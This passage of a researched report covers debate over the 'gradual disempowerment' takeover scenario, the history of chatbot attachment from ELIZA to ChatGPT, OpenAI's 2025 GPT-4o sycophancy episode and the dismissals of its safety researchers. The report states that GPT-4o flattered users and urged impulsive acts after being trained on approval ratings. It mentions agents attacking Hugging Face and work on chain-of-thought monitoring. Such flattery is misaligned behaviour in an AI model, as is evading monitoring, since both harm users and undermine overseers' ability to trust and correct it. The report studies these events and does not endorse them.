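Kulveit's explanation and his readers' both predict that most people will ignore the paper, so the lack of response isn't evidence for one over the other. If the main cause is the effort of reading it, equally long and unfamiliar papers about AI takeover should get no more attention. If people are avoiding an uncomfortable idea, even those who have read the whole paper should change the subject. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

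The most constructive critics asked for a detailed trajectory. One said that people who expected alignment to fail had once faced the same disbelief and responded by working through concrete examples. This critic suggested that if an objector says the state will handle it, Kulveit and his co-authors should describe what the state might look like in five years. Another wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and AI ended up with the power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The request was fair because such a story would address the gap in the accountants' story. Events won't follow any detailed story exactly, but writing one can show whether the steps fit together.

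### Whether the owners would lose control too

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to stage coups, gave one of the fullest replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he called rough notes after a couple of days' thought. He accepted that people might lose their wages, but pointed out that humans would still own the capital. Their AI systems could invest it for them, and the state could tax any wages that AI earned. People with money would also still choose which films, news and companions to pay for. Davidson also couldn't see why the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it.

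He concluded that the convincing versions of the story either relied on misaligned AI or ended with a small group of humans in charge. He guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. He then tried to make the best case for the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected, especially where AI systems were somewhat misaligned but did not seek power.

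One reply defending the paper distinguished formal power from real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, as its medieval predecessors did, but the King no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Owners of capital might likewise keep their formal ownership but lose their influence. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Parliament executed one king and another was overthrown, so the history looks more like a takeover followed by sensible surrender.

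The same reply disputed Davidson's account of culture, arguing that people don't bring fixed tastes to the market because culture forms them. Its example was Elon Musk, who appears to be influenced by people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous political accounts on his platform, though he is vastly richer than they are. Davidson answered that Musk had remained powerful and that humans would own the AI systems making the culture. Ownership may offer little protection if the owners mainly want engagement. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out that clickbait already works this way.

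That co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they could not live off the profits of automation. This is a good objection to the idea that everyone would share in the gains. It is weaker evidence that AI would hold the wealth because, as another commenter pointed out, the same rules would restrict AI investors. More likely, rich insiders would gain at everyone else's expense.

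In a separate exchange about the paper, a defender of the argument imagined two competing groups of humans with AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected A to win, after which no humans would be in control.

A critic replied that if AI is reliably aligned, B loses almost nothing. Its AI can compete just as hard as A's and still let the humans decide what to do with the winnings, so B wins about half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B has to spend time on it. The critic supposed that B starts somewhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month on safety. B then stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens in two-sixths of cases. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's chance of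 winning with its humans in control is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That is a third of its original chance, but the critic attributed the loss to unsolved alignment and expected it to happen only once. The defender thought the loss would recur, because checking that each new system is safe would remain expensive and groups that skipped the check would move ahead. If B had to take the same gamble twice, each time from a new random starting position, its chance would fall to 1 in 36. Nobody yet knows whether safety will cost developers extra once or with every generation of AI.

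The two sides were closer on what would happen to most people. The critic didn't deny that nearly everyone might soon be out of work, and said the typical person should not find the reply reassuring. Another participant accepted that a few humans might keep control, then asked whether a world run by one to three people would be desirable or stable. Whether those few eventually lose control too matters little to people who have lost their jobs, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because preventing a small group from monopolising AI is a different task from preventing all humans from handing over power.

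### Whether a slow problem can wait

Davidson also argued that gradual disempowerment could wait even if it was real. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup is obvious, it may be too late to resist, so work on those risks is urgent. A slow loss of influence would be visible as it happened. Researchers would understand it better than they can now, they could use powerful AI to help, and people would have a growing incentive to stop it. This is a proper argument about priorities because it compares how likely the dangers are and what early work could do about them.

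Waiting for convincing evidence works only if people still have enough influence to act on it when it arrives. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose influence as the evidence grows stronger. The clearest sign that the economy no longer needs workers would be a general strike that disrupted nothing, but by then workers could no longer use strikes to force change. A stronger incentive would not help much then, since the accountants already have good reason to want the tax.

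Governments have sometimes acted quickly on slow dangers. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed a treaty to limit the chemicals that caused it. Scientists and governments have discussed climate change for decades, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990. A few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and could develop substitutes, while fossil fuels were profitable to producers and useful to almost everyone. Advanced AI also has few makers, which supports Davidson's hope that they could coordinate. But using it to replace labour would benefit firms in every industry, which makes it more like fossil fuels.

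Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions neglect hidden structural risks in favor of visible crises, and that this habit would itself help to disempower people. If so, gradual disempowerment that never produced a dramatic incident would be among the last problems to get a response.

Societies may resist earlier than this suggests. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and come into conflict over it, perhaps before AI can replace them, because expecting to lose a job can be enough to provoke this. Growing hostility to data centres in 2026 fits his prediction. Such resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely,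 but it can fail, and the social conflict Jedlička expects could itself be a serious danger.

The word "gradual" may also mislead. One reader thought it suggested decades, but fast AI progress could compress the process into a few years or even months. Davidson's case for waiting is much weaker if the whole process takes less time than passing and enforcing a major law.

Some measures would also be easier to take early. A co-author of the paper thought that the most important protection was AI's lack of strong legal rights, and expected it to fail first. Davidson wanted humans to own any AI-run company unless there was strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned. Legislators could settle this before any AI-owned company has profits to spend on lobbying. Davidson's argument is a good reason to have more people work on takeover than on gradual disempowerment, but it doesn't justify having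 nobody work on preparations that take little effort.

### Uptake through 2026

The argument spread quickly, even though its authors thought people were avoiding it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome if developers solved alignment and nothing more dramatic went wrong first. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published the original paper in its 2025 proceedings as a position paper. That format is for arguing a viewpoint, so acceptance doesn't mean the reviewers thought the scenario likely.

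By August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) had made gradual loss of control a separate category, with a flowchart leading from capable AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. That month Duvenaud explained the argument in a long interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In October BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering AI safety, published *Gradual disempowerment summary*, a short explanation by Chakravorty and Erwan (2025). A later forum essay, *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, called gradual disempowerment "one of the central failure modes of advanced AI".

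A series of workshops brought in people from the institutions that Kulveit had described as inattentive. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) listed Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy as the keynote speaker for the first, in 2025, along with speakers from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* named researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those expected at the next. It took place in San Diego in December 2025, and the draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included Alex Tamkin of Anthropic on whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The organisers then announced a third workshop for May 2026 in Berkeley, with a theme of how political systems could adapt once they no longer needed humans.

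The programmes are better evidence of interest than of changed priorities, because speakers do not commit their employers to anything. Anthropic went somewhat further in January 2026, when it published a study of how conversations with its Claude models might undermine users' own judgement. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper, also worked on the study. But it examined individual users, while the original argument is about institutions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes little provision for a danger that builds up this slowly.

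The new interest has not yet produced a solution. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said nobody had proposed an especially plausible path to a post-AGI world that respects human interests. His critics had complained that he and his co-authors lacked a plausible path to total disempowerment. Both complaints can be correct, because neither side can describe in much detail how a society would work without human labour.

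On the scale of receptions, most of the written response counts as an answer on the merits. Critics addressed the argument's premises, gave reasons for ranking other dangers higher and sometimes changed their wording when the paper's authors objected. Many also reclassified the problem as power concentration or misalignment. Researchers were already working on both, so reclassifying the problem did not mean dropping it, although that work might not cover a loss of influence that nobody had planned. Some people may have avoided the issue in private conversations with Kulveit, but his recollections are the only evidence of this. He did not report anyone trying to stop the paper or punish its authors.

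## Warnings about emotional attachment to chatbots, from Weizenbaum to ChatGPT

Anthropic's 2026 study of how Claude might weaken its users' judgement dealt with a problem Joseph Weizenbaum had noticed sixty years earlier. In the mid-1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote a simple program that held typed conversations, and some people confided in it. Leading AI researchers wrote long replies to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) but said little about those people. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. It then admitted that it had not specifically tested for this behaviour before the launch.

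### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum's program, ELIZA, looked for keywords in what a person typed and used fixed rules to rearrange the sentence. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. Someone who typed that they were unhappy might get a question about how long they had been unhappy, although the program had no information about what unhappiness is. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant.

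The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists proposed automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of making computers understand language. In his book, Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after typing a few lines to it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had suggested in 1966 that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

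Weizenbaum concluded that even short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He supported this with anecdotes and gave no count of how many users reacted this way.

### What the book warned of

ELIZA takes up only a small part of the book. According to another slide, the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum objected to using AI in some situations, not to the idea that AI was possible. He also criticized "instrumental reason", the habit of asking whether a method works without asking whether anyone should use it. One of his examples came from the Vietnam War, when scientists who wanted to stop carpet bombing thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed using landmines widely instead.

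In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced the book's main theme to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any experience that language cannot describe. The conclusion is that nobody should give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them. Weizenbaum called some projects of this kind "obscene", including Colby's work on computer therapy.

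This argument would rule out computer therapy even if no patient became attached to the program, and every patient knew exactly what it was and felt better afterwards. The book therefore contains two warnings about machines like ELIZA. One is that users will form mistaken beliefs about the program and rely on it too much, which researchers can study by observing them. The other is that putting machines in such roles will lower people's idea of what a human being is, which is much harder to test.

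### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's reply

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote the best-known attack on Weizenbaum's book. In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", he called the book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that vehement, vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse. In an early draft fragment, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum's objection to analysing living things as interacting parts would rule out medicine and experimental biology if taken literally, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it that way.

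The two men then argued over the draft in April 1976. Weizenbaum (1976) answered it point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*, and within days McCarthy (1976) said which points he would change in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. The first two rows of the table concern Weizenbaum's motives, and the rest concern his claims.

| McCarthy's objection | Weizenbaum's answer | McCarthy's response |
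|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum owes much to the political "new left" | This is "argument by irrelevant political association" | The remark is not central, and he will omit it unless he can put it more clearly |
| Weizenbaum is taking part in a struggle over academic posts at MIT | The suggestion is "bizarre and absurd" | He should reword it, but still thinks the book helps Noam Chomsky's school of linguists to ignore its rivals |
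| Weizenbaum claims that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people | He set no limit on their intelligence, but thinks it will always be alien to some human affairs | People who are deaf and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's |
| Weizenbaum denies that science is the main source of knowledge | People do not learn from science who their father is | He misspoke, and now calls science the main reliable source of general knowledge |
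| Weizenbaum wants to give up on problems that remain unsolved after twenty years | He wrote the opposite | Weizenbaum makes statements on both sides, and this inconsistency is a major fault |

McCarthy's remarks about motive were irrelevant to whether Weizenbaum was right, and McCarthy partly admitted this. But Weizenbaum had also argued by association. He put "Defense" in quotation marks when naming the US Department of Defense, and McCarthy complained that the book mentioned the department mainly to discredit ideas connected with it.

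Weizenbaum thought a computer's intelligence would be alien because it would lack the experience of growing up in a human body among people who care for it. People who are deaf and blind have that experience, so McCarthy's example of them does not fully answer Weizenbaum's point.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy came closest to a productive disagreement over psychotherapy. Weizenbaum pointed out that cutting connections in the brain's frontal lobes "cures" certain mental disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that a computer therapist would encourage patients to regard themselves as mere objects. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality should not count as a cure. Both rejected treatments that relieve symptoms by damaging the person, but they disagreed about whether anyone could know in advance that computer therapy would do this.

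McCarthy did not support any existing computer therapist and thought the work was premature until scientists understood the mind better. He asked whether it would be immoral to try if researchers tested for benefits and side effects with the usual precautions of medicine. This was a good answer to the warning about individual patients but a weaker one to the warning about culture, because a trial that follows patients for a few weeks would not detect a slow change in how a society thinks about people.

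McCarthy was also defending researchers. He thought that once people regarded Colby's work as obscene, they would start asking how to prevent it. He wanted a definition so that "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding obscenity. The request was reasonable, since Weizenbaum was asking scientists to give up research on moral grounds he had not stated precisely.

### What other reviewers did with the warning

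Other researchers were less hostile. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory told McCarthy that his review was well done and to the point, but enclosed *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976), in which he listed the book's good points and wrote that its harsh accusations obscured some important concerns.

Buchanan thought the book deserved discussion despite its "backbiting". His most serious objection was that Weizenbaum had questioned whether a decision to stop dangerous research even needed an explanation. Buchanan replied that the public and legislators could not make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons for theirs. He added that almost any interesting research has side effects nobody can foresee, so Weizenbaum's guidelines would forbid too much. Buchanan proposed building programs that could show how they reached a conclusion, so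 that people could question and overrule them.

People could still confide in such a program. Buchanan mentioned ELIZA's users only in passing, writing that people had read too much into a simple program and that this profoundly disturbed Weizenbaum. McCarthy's April reply did not mention them. Weizenbaum was partly responsible for this neglect, because he had surrounded the observation with much broader claims about science and society, and he did not mention ELIZA in his answer to McCarthy either.

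Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, eventually took up the subject in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. The version he sent to McCarthy in March (Lederberg, 1976) does not discuss psychotherapy, but the later one does. In the later version, he asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused. They might have found the exercise useful while knowing that they were talking to themselves, much as a reader can gain insight from a book. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that computer therapy worked and was worth its cost. He was sceptical, but did not want to treat his scepticism as conclusive.

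These questions were directly about the warning, and Weizenbaum's anecdotes could not answer them. A secretary who asks for privacy may believe that a program understands her, or she may just not want her employer to read what she types.

Lederberg (1976) told Buchanan in September that he had changed one sentence after Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, pointed out an unintended interpretation. It was probably the one saying that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may result, because that sentence is missing from the later version. Weizenbaum (1976) noted the same month that McCarthy, by contrast, seemed disinclined to change his review.

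Researchers answered most of Weizenbaum's book on its merits, though they sometimes attacked his motives. Nobody blocked or punished him. Stanford planned to print the three reviews together and invited him to comment on them, and he remained a professor at MIT. But his colleagues largely did not address his observation about users.

### Between ELIZA and ChatGPT

The argument faded without a resolution. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that he had already commented on such views at "more than sufficient length". In *What I'm Reading This Week*, Sandvig (2015) described Weizenbaum's book as a contribution to a debate "that has now passed by", citing the question of whether computers would serve as psychotherapists. ChatGPT appeared seven years later, and many people began using it as a therapist.

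Not all of Weizenbaum's book has held up. The historian Sarasin (2022) reread it and found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory, a view close to McCarthy's. But people at the centre of the industry have since had experiences like those of ELIZA's users. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* opens with a post by OpenAI's head of safety, who had just had "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT's new voice mode.

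Researchers have also begun to run the experiments that Lederberg wanted. In 2025 a Dartmouth team led by Michael Heinz reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Over four weeks, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it, a much larger improvement than in the control group. This is good evidence that computer therapy can help some people. However, the control group was on a waiting list, and the researchers monitored Therabot's messages, which nobody does for most conversations with general chatbots.

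Researchers from OpenAI and MIT published a less encouraging trial the same year. They asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence at the end. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. OpenAI was therefore already studying emotional reliance a month before it released the update it soon had to withdraw.

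### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version was overly sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health and encourage them to rely on the model emotionally.

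OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Adding a new training signal reduces the influence of the existing ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering answer 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings make up 40 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, so training favours flattery even though the main signal has not changed.

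OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The changes involved thumbs-up data, memory and how current the model's information was, and the company did not blame the thumbs-up data alone. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI offered only an early assessment of how they had interacted.

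### Why the testers' doubts did not stop the release

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. In the A/B test, which compared the new version with the existing one, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it.

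Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, an exercise OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these impressions but relied on the favourable user data instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

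The testers had noticed a symptom without identifying the danger, so managers did not ignore a prediction of harm. But OpenAI had less excuse than a company facing an unknown problem, because its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it. The release process still included no test for sycophancy, so anyone who felt uneasy about the model had no measurement to set against the good results.

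The good results were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably score well on a measure of approval, whether or not it is good for its users.

OpenAI's managers recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. The company then promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce small updates as well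 as large ones.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published measurements showing that the model was about 70 per cent less sycophantic than recent versions of GPT-4o. In October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. These are OpenAI's own reports, and they don't show how the company would act if a popular new model did badly on such a test.

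Users' reaction to GPT-5 showed how strong their attachment to GPT-4o had become. When OpenAI removed the older model, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some of the protesters preferred GPT-4o for their work, but others described losing a friend. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Persuasion, distress and the lawsuits

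On 15 April 2025, shortly before that month's update, OpenAI dropped persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour, from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version had tracked it alongside risks such as cyberattacks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a medium risk, just above the threshold for that rating. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

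This decision probably did not cause the sycophancy episode. OpenAI's persuasion tests measured whether a model could change someone's mind, whereas a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what the person already thinks. But the episode was a bad sign for the new arrangement. Within two weeks of reclassifying persuasion as a matter for the Model Spec, OpenAI released a model that broke the Spec's rule on sycophancy because no release test enforced that rule. The separate framework OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements does include harmful manipulation.

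In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people may be in more than one group.

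These figures show how many people a change in the model's behaviour could affect, but not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them may get useful help from a chatbot. Researchers would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who did not use it to find its effect.

Several families have blamed ChatGPT for a relative's death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot have contributed, and his parents' case concerns the design of GPT-4o more generally.

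Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. OpenAI still faced suits over suicides in March 2026, when Thubron (2026) suggested in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company would not want to add to its legal problems by allowing erotic conversations.

### The dispute over adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced a plan to let users who had verified their age have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He wanted it to "treat adult users like adults." OpenAI also set up a council of outside advisers on well-being and AI, including experts in psychology and cognitive neuroscience.

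At a meeting in January 2026, OpenAI told its advisory council that it would go ahead with its plan to allow sexual chats. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the members as unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could access the sexual chats. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The report's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

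OpenAI's staff had identified similar dangers. Documents the newspaper reviewed list compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme content, and less time for offline relationships. A spokeswoman responded that the company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they needed people in the real world. OpenAI planned to allow only text and to monitor the long-term effects.

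The two main objections call for different remedies. Better age checks could keep children out, but they would not help an adult who becomes dependent on the chatbot. Altman's principle carries some weight for adults, who are free to read erotic fiction that may be bad for them. But the council was concerned about a product that, unlike a novel, adapts to its user and replies at any hour.

OpenAI's age checks were not ready in any case. People familiar with the matter said its age-prediction system at one point classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though not all would have looked for sexual content. OpenAI could reduce the number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but that would lock out more adults. The spokeswoman said the system performed about as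 well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof.

OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as improving intelligence and personality. The Wall Street Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems also contributed. Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counted two earlier delays.

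The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. The council's unanimous objection in January had not changed the plan. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a Financial Times report of growing pushback over "unhealthy attachments" and the exposure of minors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which suggests that it now took the warning seriously. But OpenAI also dropped its video app Sora that week as it turned towards business customers, and Thubron reports that investors were worried too.

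The feature remained on hold in early September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotic content still applied.

### Beiermeister's dismissal and Hitzig's resignation

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed adult mode. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues the company could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers and that its measures against child-exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI had dismissed her in January.

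OpenAI said it dismissed her over a complaint of sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". Nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as the findings of an investigation or a record of how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. The company's later decision to shelve adult mode suggests that her concerns were reasonable, but it doesn't show why she was dismissed.

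Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Explaining her decision in the *New York Times*, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She argued that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had revealed.

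OpenAI had promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not sell users' data to advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but she feared that later versions would break them once the company depended on the revenue, a pattern she had seen at Facebook. She did not object to all advertising, but she suggested alternatives, including charging businesses more to subsidise free access and giving an independent body real power over how the company uses conversations.

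Her forecast is about future decisions, so the early advertisements can't confirm or refute it. The sycophancy episode gives it some support. OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users, which unintentionally made it flatter them. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has a similar incentive to make the chatbot hard to leave. Subscriptions already create some of this incentive, and advertising would strengthen it.

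### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI has been more willing to restrict ChatGPT for children than for adults. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) reports that this version has tighter limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

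Elgan called the teen version of ChatGPT an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot harms people and keeps the harmful features for adults because they are profitable. That goes too far, because societies protect children from many things that they let adults choose. But the rule against the chatbot claiming affection for the user does show that OpenAI can act on the risk of emotional attachment. OpenAI could apply the same rule to adults, who would lose little that they need.

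Setting such a rule does not ensure that the model follows it. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 7 October 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses media and technology for families, had tested the teen version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised.

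## Disputed dismissals of safety researchers at OpenAI, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI has also dismissed researchers whose job was to keep advanced AI under control. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned members of its board that foreign governments could steal its technology. Around the start of October 2026 it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had warned that people were losing the ability to monitor how AI models reason. OpenAI accused all four of mishandling confidential information and denied that their warnings were the reason. As with Beiermeister, it has not published the findings of its investigations.

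### Stolen models and unreadable reasoning

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, he said he had written a memo the year before calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". He feared foreign actors would steal the company's model weights or main algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Algorithmic secrets would help a rival build a similar model for less. He said colleagues and a few leaders mostly found the memo helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to some board members.

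OpenAI's security did have weaknesses. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee forum, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI said it had dealt with that breach before Aschenbrenner joined, so it may not be the incident he meant.

The warnings of 2026 concerned the written reasoning of AI models. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and people can search this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. OpenAI's researchers read chains of thought to investigate how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. A Wall Street Journal reconstruction, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how the three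 tried to protect this way of monitoring models. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve it. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

By summer 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer but write down fewer of the steps. Such models might be more capable, so a company that ruled them out alone could fall behind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to rule them out together. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

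Wang was mainly concerned about the speed of AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, credits her with coining the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing it. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that popularised the term. The three therefore had a good deal of support inside the company.

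### From the warnings to the dismissals

Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that the human resources department formally warned him for it. He said someone from the department also told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. In spring 2024 a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI, the right level of security and the loyalty of his team. OpenAI then searched his work files and found that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

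Aschenbrenner said the company told him explicitly that it was dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated his concerns but that they had not led to his departure.

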